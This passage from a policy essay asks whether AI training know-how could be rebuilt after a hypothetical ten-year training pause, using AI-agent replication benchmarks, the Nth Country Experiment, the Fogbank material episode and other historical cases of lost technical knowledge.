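Their test uses a public contest in which people try to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives the program that held one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Its score is the share of the improvement that it recovers,

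(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new),

where each t is a training time. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9, it has recovered half.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent when it had pseudocode, a simplified program outlining the change. With a description in ordinary prose it recovered between 16 and 26 percent, depending on how it organised its search, and with a summary in the style of a research paper between 12 and 25 percent. With all three hints together it recovered 46 percent at best. All three hints described the same change, so the form of the record made a large difference. An archivist with limited time therefore has a reason to save programs and exact lists of changes before polished explanations.

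More text didn't always help. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes that broke the program. With all three hints, it recovered about 40 percent. One record depended on a new PyTorch feature that may not have been in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues supplied documentation for the feature, o3-mini's score fell from 10 percent to 6 percent.

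The most worrying result for a rebuilding team came when the agents had to build on their own work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement. On the second, it recovered 60 percent when it started from the correct program but about 20 percent when it started from its own. On the third, still building on its own work, it recovered nothing. A frontier training program contains far more than three improvements, and the 2037 engineers would often have no correct version to return to.

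These models date from early 2025, and AI systems have since improved on the human records. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the contest time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of changes. It was the third AI system to contribute to the record, and its small gain came from carefully tuning the existing program. Agents can still badly misjudge their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) covers 310 experiments from eight agent runs in the same contest. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16 percent really beat the best time so far in that run, yet the agents built on 91 percent of them. People make this mistake too, and it is easiest to make without a reliable result to compare with.

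### Help that a long pause would take away

The successful cases may be weak evidence for a high floor on the know-how that survives in writing, because the rebuilders had much more than text. All of them worked in a busy field. Rethink Priorities estimates that a core team for a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of combined experience with models of several billion parameters or more. Epoch AI's researchers could write to DeepMind and get an answer, whereas many of the laser builders in Collins's study could not get one without a personal contact. The ByteDance group had a strong open-weight model and a well-maintained training framework, and the human experts in PaperBench could use AI assistants. After a ten-year pause, the 2037 team might have none of these advantages.

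How much this weakens the evidence depends on what the pause permits. If people may still train models with a few billion parameters, they can gain the experience that Cottier's calculation requires, and the GPT-3 case remains a fair guide to rebuilding a model of GPT-3's size. But a frontier run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law would need about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3. Nobody has tried to copy a model trained at that scale from a published description, and most such models have no description detailed enough to make an attempt possible.

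The agents avoid part of this problem because they worked without colleagues. However, they had learned from an enormous amount of writing about machine learning, which both groups of testers acknowledge may have included some of the solutions. On the other hand, they had only hours for each task, whereas the 2037 team has three years and can hold meetings, train its own specialists and try again. The agents' scores could therefore be higher or lower than a newly assembled team would achieve.

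In a proper test, able engineers from another field would get an archive, a cluster and a year or two to work, and would be forbidden to contact anyone who had trained a large model. This would cost much less than a frontier training run. Nobody seems to have tried it for AI, but the US government did something similar for nuclear bomb design in the 1960s, called the Nth Country Experiment.

### Knowing that it can be done

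One kind of help would certainly survive a pause. The 2037 engineers would know that large language models work, and this removes much of the risk from the search. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some result is possible at all. If it is possible, exactly one of ten equally promising methods will produce it. After eight failures, the chance that the result is possible has fallen to

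(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 percent,

and a sensible manager might cancel the project. A team that knows somebody has already done it would keep going, because one of the two remaining methods must work.

The history of GPT-3 suggests that such knowledge matters in practice. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but had lacked a clear understanding of how useful such a model would be and how reliably it would improve with size. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six months, and plausibly between one and eighteen, for anyone else to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it.

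That is a fairly modest saving, and it went to companies that could act on the news immediately. EleutherAI knew that GPT-3 existed but still couldn't build a model of that size. In the example of the ten methods, a team that knows one of them works still has to find out which. If each takes a month to test, this will take five and a half months on average, while a document that names the right method reduces it to one month.

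This knowledge also adds nothing to the value of an archive, since a team with no documents would have it too. An archive can, however, preserve more precise knowledge of what is possible. The ByteDance group kept looking for faults when its model scored 30 percent because DeepSeek had published a score of 47 percent from the same starting model. Without that number, the group might have accepted 30 percent as the limit of the method. People will remember for decades that the models of the 2020s could write programs and solve hard mathematics problems, but they won't remember what a particular model should score halfway through its training unless somebody has kept the figures.

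## Nuclear weapons design: can a technology be forgotten?

People have been rebuilding nuclear weapons from other people's designs for much longer than they have been rebuilding AI models. Weapons laboratories have also been through something like a training pause. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so its laboratories have had to keep up their skills without full-scale tests.

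The best-known argument that a technology can disappear while its documents survive is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped for long enough, later builders would have to reinvent the bomb rather than simply copy it. The essay became chapter 10 of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

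### The uninvention argument

The physics in widely distributed textbooks will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Skills are easier to lose, because people who stop practising get worse, and their skills die with them unless they have trained successors. If building a bomb takes such skills as well as physics, a halt that outlasts the trained people removes skills the next builders need. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that two generations would be long enough for this to happen. They see no reason in principle why recreating a lost skill should be easier than creating it was.

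Few people would deny that skills fade without practice, so the argument depends on whether building a bomb requires a lot of unwritten skill and whether relearning that skill would be slow even with the old documents.

The first claim builds on Collins's 1974 study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design, and several British laboratories tried to make their own. Collins found that nearly all the laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Published articles weren't enough; among other things, they left out the length of a certain wire, which had to be short for the laser to work. Some people built working lasers by copying a layout they had seen, without realising that the wire's length mattered.

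The study shows how the skill spread, but not how long an isolated laboratory would have needed to develop it. The British physicists could visit a colleague, so they had little reason to keep trying alone for years.

MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same pattern in nuclear weapons, beginning with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that contained the basic idea of the bomb and much of the physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that once there was enough plutonium, the rest would be easy. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

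Much of this growth came from practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at the same instant. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. But it's hard to tell how much of the missing knowledge was tacit because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, some of it may have been written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists hadn't learned.

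### What designers mean by judgment

The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a program had given the right answer.

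Designers therefore relied on what they called judgment, a sense of which parts of a program to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter. One tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook and gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The country had only about fifty good designers.

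Manufacturing also depended on the designers' judgment. When a component got a small scratch, the factory asked the laboratory whether it could still use the part. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

These designers had a motive to stress their own importance, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. But colleagues who supported a ban and the laboratories' computer specialists also said that judgment was necessary. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked on small, highly efficient weapons, in which a slight error can ruin the result. A large, crude bomb tolerates more error, so designing one probably takes less judgment.

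### How the bomb spread

If written knowledge were enough, later countries should have built the bomb much faster than the first one did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates:

| Country | Start | First test | Contact with earlier builders | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
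| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet case comes closest to a test of documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people to copy it. An official wondered why he needed so many, but Khariton ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

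Britain had to reinvent much of the bomb even though it had people who had worked on the original, as well as documents. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had been at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping to save Britain from repeating the work. They could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but because nobody in the mission had seen every part of the work, there were gaps in what they knew. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium, for example. The British set out to copy the American bomb but eventually changed the design, and they took longer than the Americans had.

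These dates don't measure the difficulty of design by itself. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour than design. As with breakout time for AI, an outsider sees only how long the slower task took. Countries also differed in how urgently they worked and how much they could spend.

The two tasks are somewhat easier to tell apart in Pakistan's programme. If news reports are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. According to Dennis, this seems to have done little to speed up the programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official who said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

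Iraq tried to make up for its lack of skill by buying furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs from Western companies, and its engineers searched the open literature thoroughly. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs, all primitive, and had not settled on a practical one. A shortage of skilled people slowed both the design work and the production of uranium. Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, so a lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

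But other facts in the same record count against a strong version of the argument. Reinvention was slow and expensive, but as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every later country's first test worked. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for the first working device and less for improvements to it.

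### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore set out to learn how much outsiders could do with public documents. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them had worked on weapons. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might get the bomb.

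Under the rules described in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists could read only unclassified literature. They requested calculations and experiments in writing, and laboratory staff did the work using publicly known techniques. All communication with the supervising committee was also in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. The organizers deliberately prevented the kind of personal contact that had helped Collins's laser builders.

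The physicists chose a plutonium bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, partly because it was a harder and more interesting problem than a uranium bomb. They finished in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. A State Department notice called the design workable. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that the physicists weren't told whether their design would work until after their last briefing. James Frank, the weapons designer who had edited the project's reports, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

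Two reviewers at Livermore, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote that the laboratory's own calculations differed from some of the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The government has removed most of the details from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how serious these objections were.

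*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), recounts that the summary report caused a stir in 2003 because it seemed to show that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. Frank's remark to the physicists, however, is evidence that at least one experienced designer did.

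Even if the design was sound, the physicists didn't show that they could build it. The organisers had excluded engineering, fabrication and plutonium production from the start, so the physicists never had to cast an explosive charge or machine a plutonium core. Tasks like these made Los Alamos grow to 3,000 people. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the real obstacle was getting plutonium or uranium, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports this for the know-how needed to design a bomb, but it didn't test the know-how needed to build one.

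The physicists also had advantages that a reader with only an archive would lack. Livermore's staff carried out their experiments, so the team got reliable results without learning how to make the measurements. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team thought it helped to know that a bomb was possible and to have two decades of new publications on explosives and reactors.

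Livermore in effect measured the minimum design knowledge that physicists could recover from written sources. For a basic bomb, they could recover a lot, which weakens the claim that design always requires an experienced designer's judgment. They could recover much less for a hydrogen bomb, the next step, because they saw no way to design a credible one without testing.

### What happened when testing stopped

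The first long halt in testing was a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Designers kept working but had to rely more on their computer programs, and some senior people left towards the end. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that everyone came to trust the programs more during this time, and that younger people trusted them most. But the designers' knowledge had become less reliable. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected one component, which raised doubts about many of the weapons in the arsenal.

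The halt that began in 1992 has lasted much longer, and the government has spent heavily to limit the damage. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, one laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The resulting programme, Stockpile Stewardship, cost $4.5 billion a year at first and has since grown to more than $8 billion. It paid for the world's most powerful laser and a machine for studying how parts of a weapon move as explosives compress them.

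The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes how this changed designers' work and training. He divides the history of weapons science into charismatic, routine and virtual periods. In the first, designers had to invent the craft. In the second, they learned it as apprentices, by proposing designs to senior colleagues and seeing what happened when the laboratory tested one. In the third, they work with simulations and laser experiments. Their tasks include reinterpreting test data that has sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and converting old programs for new supercomputers.

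Documents can become more valuable after testing stops. Nuclear weapons designers in the 1960s could settle many questions with another test, but their successors have to get the answers from old measurements. If an earlier designer didn't record how an instrument was set up, nobody can repeat the explosion to find out.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, thinks the uninvention argument focuses too much on what individual designers know. He says the skill is spread across many specialties, and that the ability to coordinate them is itself tacit. He also argues that after testing ended, the laboratories' knowledge both shrank and changed form.

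His first point could mean that a loss is either less or more likely. If many groups share the skill, the retirement of a few dozen designers is less damaging than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared. But a laboratory could keep competent people in every specialty and still lose the knowledge of how to combine their work. The same could happen with frontier training. One team's manual may cover how to filter data and another's how to divide a model among chips, without either covering who should decide to stop a run when each team thinks the other's work is at fault.

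Sims's second point makes it harder to say whether anything has been forgotten. Today's designers may understand some of the physics better than their predecessors did, even though few of them have ever designed a weapon and seen it explode. The United States also kept its laboratories open and staffed, yet still had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank. MacKenzie and Spinardi's main prediction, which is about work that stops completely for two generations, remains untested.

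### Degrees of irreversibility

Most of these cases fall somewhere between "forgotten" and "remembered". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as a spectrum, starting from a 2011 study that ranked forms of disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a country takes its bombs apart but keeps the pieces. Near the other, it gives up its weapons and all the means of making them. Ritchie would extend the scale to countries that also restrict or give up civilian nuclear power, since reactors and their staff would make it easier to rearm.

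He distinguishes adequate irreversibility from total irreversibility, which he considers unattainable. A country that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably succeed. Disarmament can still make this harder by dismantling the whole system that produces weapons, including its materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs. People have to maintain such a system by training recruits, writing manuals, modernising factories and persuading politicians to keep paying.

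MacKenzie and Spinardi also claim only a modest effect. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a weapons programme down and gives others a better chance of noticing it. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* mentions that South Africa took some short cuts to a crude bomb, yet American intelligence could follow even this small, secret programme in reasonable detail. For a training pause, too, a longer rebuild is useful mainly if inspectors are watching and governments are ready to respond.

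### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference is that an AI training program produces the model itself, while a weapons simulation only predicts how a bomb will behave, and people still have to build the bomb from metal and explosives. If an archive contains the training program and the data, and a team can get both working on its chips, the team doesn't need a separate manufacturing craft like the one the Nth Country Experiment left out. It still has to assemble and run a large cluster, but civilian data centres keep many of those skills in use.

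AI engineers can also learn from their mistakes much faster than weapons designers can. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and designers mostly get a combined result that several theories may explain. In a training run, engineers can see the prediction error at every step and restart with a different setting, as the OPT team did. Rebuilding a lost skill by trial and error should therefore be much faster in AI.

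This advantage shrinks if a pause forbids the largest runs. Engineers would then, much like weapons designers under a test ban, have small experiments, theory and old data, but no full-scale tests. They might also repeat the mistake of the 1958 moratorium. A team that spent ten years predicting the results of large runs from small ones could become very confident in its predictions simply because nobody had been able to test them.

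AI work permitted during a pause would help preserve training know-how, much as civilian nuclear power helps preserve weapons know-how. Reactor engineers learn to handle nuclear materials and predict how neutrons behave, and both skills would help a bomb programme. A pause that allows small training runs is therefore easier to reverse, on Ritchie's scale, than one that doesn't, but the small models would also continue to bring benefits.

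Written instructions also go out of date faster in AI training than in weapons design. A correct measurement of plutonium from 1945 will still be correct in 2037, but a training recipe becomes outdated when the chips it was fitted to no longer exist.

Finally, the uninvention argument assumes a longer halt and a smaller group of experts than a ten-year training pause would involve. Suppose 5 percent of the people with a skill leave the field for good every year and nobody replaces them. After ten years 60 percent would remain, and after fifty years 8 percent. A country that started with fifty weapons designers would have about thirty after ten years and four after fifty. If 10,000 people had relevant frontier training skills when a pause began, about 6,000 would be left after ten years and nearly 800 after fifty.

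Most of the engineers who trained frontier models in 2027 would be alive and of working age in 2037, though many would be out of practice and might not remember the details that matter most. The 2037 team has to depend on documents because it cannot reach any of these engineers. After a pause of that length, this would be more because they were unwilling or not allowed to help than because the knowledge had been forgotten.

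## Fogbank and other products that surviving records could not reproduce

The weapons laboratories kept their designers at work after 1992, but the government stopped making some of the materials the weapons needed. One of them, known only by the code name Fogbank, was out of production for almost twenty years, about twice as long as the imagined pause of 2027 to 2037. Engineers then had to make it again with few records and almost none of the original staff. They succeeded, but later than planned, partly because the original makers had never known everything their process depended on.

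### A material that came out too pure

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government keeps Fogbank's composition and purpose secret, but an official once called it "interstage material". For that reason, most outside experts think it sits between the atomic bomb that starts the explosion and the fusion stage that follows, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

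The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until around 1989, when the last W76 warhead was finished. The production line closed and workers later dismantled it, leaving only a small pilot plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* attributes the closure at least partly to the material's extreme hazard.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what went wrong. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. If 5 percent had left each year, most would still have been there, so people evidently leave much faster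 when their plant closes.

NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material, but it carried out all three parts badly. It used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons. When work resumed, engineers learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did fewer trials than planned.

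NNSA also dropped the substitute, because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again. It had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead programme. The better reasons for dropping the substitute were that the Navy preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests, and that computer models could not yet show the substitute would behave the same way.

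The new plant opened about a year late, in roughly March 2006. A year later, engineers found problems in the final batches. NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for laboratories and factories across the weapons complex, but NNSA still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead. Production succeeded in spring 2008, and the warhead was ready that September.

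GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing the production problems cost $22 million, reviving the effort to develop the substitute cost $23 million, and keeping the idle assembly plant and its technicians ready cost $24 million. Accounts that give a total of $92 million count the substitute's $23 million twice.

Los Alamos explained the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. As The War Zone recounts, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records. The original purification method had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later manufacturing step depended on that change. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the finished material worse. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

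The records did not mention the impurity's role because the original makers did not know about it, and they had never tested for the impurity or controlled it. Interviewing every technician in 1990 would not have recovered the missing fact, because it was not tacit knowledge, which somebody has but hasn't expressed. The old production line had put the right amount of the impurity into the material for years without anyone intending it, and would have kept doing so if the new engineers had not improved a step.

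The old records did contain a clue, because the original scientists had noted production failures similar to the ones the new team saw. But they had not found the cause, and an AI training logbook can often record only the symptoms of a failure too.

### Lost knowledge or poor management?

Supporters of a proposed new warhead cited the Fogbank episode, and the loss of experienced staff, as evidence that the country couldn't keep refurbishing its old weapons forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which advocates maintaining the existing weapons until they can be abolished, uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite. It argues that restarting production only needed some emphasis.

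In August 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited GAO's evidence to argue that poor planning and incompetent management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained people or modern plants. The Arms Control Association likewise blames an unrealistic timetable, disputes over safety procedures and poor oversight.

GAO's findings strongly support this reading. The construction schedule left no room for delays. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and NNSA imposed stricter ones late in the project, so the contractor had to install earthquake-resistant equipment. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction and couldn't settle the dispute. GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's.

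In the *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009), NNSA denied ever losing the recipe but said that retirements had made it harder to build a new production line from scratch. The denial is defensible if "recipe" means a list of steps, since the engineers could reconstruct one. It also holds if the word means instructions that reliably produce good material, but only because nobody had ever written any.

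The two readings are compatible. NNSA had estimated that engineers would need two years in the new plant to test and perfect the process. They started around March 2006 and were making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so the estimate was about right, although the emergency effort probably sped up the second year. The engineers needed two years to relearn the process because knowledge had been lost, but poor management left them only one before the deadline. If the plant had opened on time, they might well have solved the impurity problem without delaying the warhead, though they would have had much less to relearn if production had never stopped.

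Some of the poor management also reflected lost experience. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. A government that restarts frontier training after a long pause could face the same difficulty with large clusters, even if it has excellent records of the training itself.

Fogbank doesn't account for all of the W76's problems, however. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) cites a newspaper report that the Navy had received no refurbished warheads by late May 2009. By then NNSA had been producing Fogbank for about a year and said the material was no longer delaying deliveries.

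### An engine, some drawings and an old requirement

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. The drawings survived, despite a popular story that NASA lost them, but they didn't fully describe the engines that workers had built. Welders and machinists had fitted and adjusted many parts by hand, and they did not record every change on the drawings.

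When NASA considered a modern version of the F-1 in 2012, young engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center took a stored engine apart. They scanned the pieces to make a digital model, which gave them details that the drawings lacked. In January 2013 they fired the engine's gas generator, the small burner that drives the fuel pumps. But NASA never ordered a new version, so the project doesn't show how long it would have taken to build a complete, working engine.

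The Energy Department's inspector general reported in 2014 that nuclear weapons sites could not always find the original drawings or the records of how weapons and their parts had actually been built. Weak controls also left some classified drawings open to unauthorised changes, which can be harder to notice than a missing drawing because an altered one may look normal. For decades the agencies in charge had not treated these records as a priority.

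A document can also survive intact and still mislead its readers. While NNSA was struggling with Fogbank, it was refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, and planned to reuse a plastic from the old bombs. According to GAO, the plastic failed tests under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million developing a better one, which did not hold its shape. The tests followed military requirements from the 1960s, but the armed forces no longer used the bomb under those conditions.

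The military should have reviewed the requirement in 2001 or 2002. It took two more years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to change it. NNSA then went back to the old plastic, which nobody made anymore, and took what it needed from retired bombs. The engineers had read the specification correctly, but it stated only what the bomb had to withstand, not why or whether that was still necessary.

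### A machine built from drawings alone

Documents are sometimes enough to reproduce a product. In the late 1840s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator with thousands of metal parts, but never built it. The Science Museum in London began building one from his drawings in 1985 and had a working calculating section by 1991. The builders used modern machine tools but kept to a precision that workshops of Babbage's time could have achieved.

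Babbage's drawings contained mistakes and omissions, which the builders had to correct. They could do this because each part had a clear mechanical purpose and ordinary arithmetic showed whether the machine gave the right answers. There was also no earlier machine whose makers might have made unrecorded adjustments. Everything Babbage knew about the design came from thinking and drawing, so most of it was already on paper.

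Parts of AI training resemble this machine. For example, a program that splits a layer across chips has a clear purpose, and engineers can check its output against that of a simpler program. The mix of data in a training set is more like Fogbank. Developers choose it largely by seeing what works, and nobody can fully explain why one mix gives a better model than another.

### Four causes and their counterparts in AI

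The failures above have four different causes, and saving a model's code, data and weights would help with some much more than others.

| Cause | Example | Likeliest counterpart in AI training | Would saved code, data and weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written but lost | Missing warhead drawings | A deleted dataset or an overwritten settings file | Yes, if the versions match |
| Never known | The impurity in Fogbank | An unnoticed bug or quirk in the data that helped the model or shaped other settings | Only while nobody changes the process |
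| Written but unreadable without context | The B61 requirement | A setting that suited old chips or an abandoned goal | No |
| Known but unwritten | Hand adjustments to the F-1 | Changes that engineers made during a run, and their reasons | Partly |

Lost files are the easiest problem to prevent, because digital copies are cheap. If each copy has an independent 20 percent chance of disappearing during a pause, the chance of losing all three of three copies is 0.8 percent. But an archive can contain every file and still not show which ones belong together. Five versions of a filter program, four of the dataset and six of the settings make 120 combinations, and perhaps only one of them produced the model. Developers can prevent this by listing the exact files used in each run, with a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each. Altering a file would almost certainly change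 its checksum, so the list would also expose the kind of tampering that the inspector general worried about.

Hidden dependencies are harder to deal with. Suppose an unnoticed bug makes the training software average errors incorrectly, and engineers choose the learning rate by trial and error while the bug is present. Years later, another team fixes the bug and finds that the recorded learning rate works badly. Like the Fogbank engineers, they have made the result worse by improving one step. The same could happen with data if an old filter let through messy forum discussions that taught the model something useful, and a stricter filter removed them.

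With the original code and data, the 2037 team could avoid this by running the same code on the same data, much as if Y-12 had kept its old production line. But the team would soon have to rewrite the code for new chips, whose arithmetic may round numbers differently, and a larger model would need more text than the old dataset contains. Changing one thing at a time and comparing small models trained before and after each change would catch many of these problems.

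Los Alamos did something similar when it made plutonium cores for warheads. *The Pit Production Story* (2003) describes the rubber bands that held a marking mask in place on each core. The first batch was pure rubber, but the second contained an extra ingredient that would have left a residue. A materials review board studied the new rubber and rejected it. The board already knew that residue was harmful. It is much harder to test for the loss of something that nobody knows is useful, and in AI the effect might appear only in models too large to compare cheaply.

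The original weights help here because they show what the old process produced. If the team's new model does worse than the old one on some task, the engineers know they have lost something, even if they don't yet know what. AI engineers can also use substitutes more freely than weapons engineers can. NNSA could not explode a warhead to test its alternative material, but an AI team can train a model with a different method and measure the result.

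Code can add to the problem of missing context. DeepSeek's rule of sending each token to at most four machines suited its network at the time. Because DeepSeek explained the rule, a later reader can see when it no longer applies. Large programs contain thousands of unexplained choices, and a cautious team may keep them all, as NNSA kept testing for conditions that no longer mattered. Engineers can remove a limit on communication and measure the speed within minutes. A setting meant to prevent trouble in the third month of training takes much longer to test, so a sentence explaining its purpose can save far more work than it takes to write.

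Weights are least useful for recovering adjustments that nobody wrote down. NASA's engineers could measure a weld on the F-1, but nobody can look at a model's parameters and see that an engineer skipped some bad data at step 40,000. The code might not show it either, if the engineer typed the change as a command and never saved it. Outsiders know about the OPT team's many changes to the learning rate because the team kept a logbook. A series of checkpoints with automatic records of every command would preserve what engineers did, but their reasons would survive only if they had written them down.

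## What laboratories write down internally

Frontier developers write down far more than they publish. Their private files could fill many gaps in technical reports and could stay on company servers long after the staff had left. But no frontier developer seems to have published an inventory of its internal records. The public evidence comes mostly from court cases and a few remarks by former employees, so any account of these records is partly guesswork.

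### Seven kinds of record

Software companies and open AI projects commonly keep the records below. Frontier developers presumably keep them too, but outsiders can't tell how completely.

| Record | Contents | What it could give a rebuilding team | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository with change history | The program, and each change with its date, author and a short note | Architecture, chip layout, data filters | The alternatives the author rejected |
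| Configuration files | The settings a program reads when it starts | Optimizer settings, training schedule, data mixture | Reasons, and changes typed in during the run |
| Experiment tracker | Settings and error curves, saved automatically for each run | Failed experiments, trials behind each setting, total cost | Why somebody stopped a run |
| Incident reports | The symptoms, cause and remedy of a serious fault | Failed fixes, and the reasons for later changes | Small faults |
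| Design documents | A proposal and the arguments for it | Reasons for the architecture, data and chip layout | What happened afterwards |
| Chat | Questions, guesses and disputes as they arose | Reasons and small tricks | Context, and anything people settled aloud |
| Evaluation results | Test scores for each checkpoint | Targets for each stage, including post-training | How to reach them |

The experiment tracker could add the most to the published record. It automatically saves failed runs as well as successful ones, whereas a failure gets into a paper only if a researcher decides to write about it. If DeepSeek kept a tracker, adding up the chip-hours in it would give much of the cost of the trials that the company's $5.576 million training cost figure left out.

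But a tracker can't show why a run ended at step 4,000. The idea may have failed, or a more urgent project may have needed the chips. If a third of 3,000 abandoned runs ended for reasons unrelated to the idea, a reader who counts all 3,000 as failures will reject a thousand settings that nobody properly tested.

The reader often has to connect several records to find the reason. A note in the repository may say only "see thread", and the thread may explain that the prediction error jumped after a change to the data. If the company deletes old chats, that explanation is lost, which could be a serious problem at some developers. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company ran on the chat service Slack and that he received only about ten emails while there. He worked on a coding product, so his account doesn't show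 how the teams behind the largest training runs kept their records.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Trade-secret cases give a rare view of laboratories' internal files. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. Copies like these preserve text and diagrams but probably lose the comments, links and edit history.

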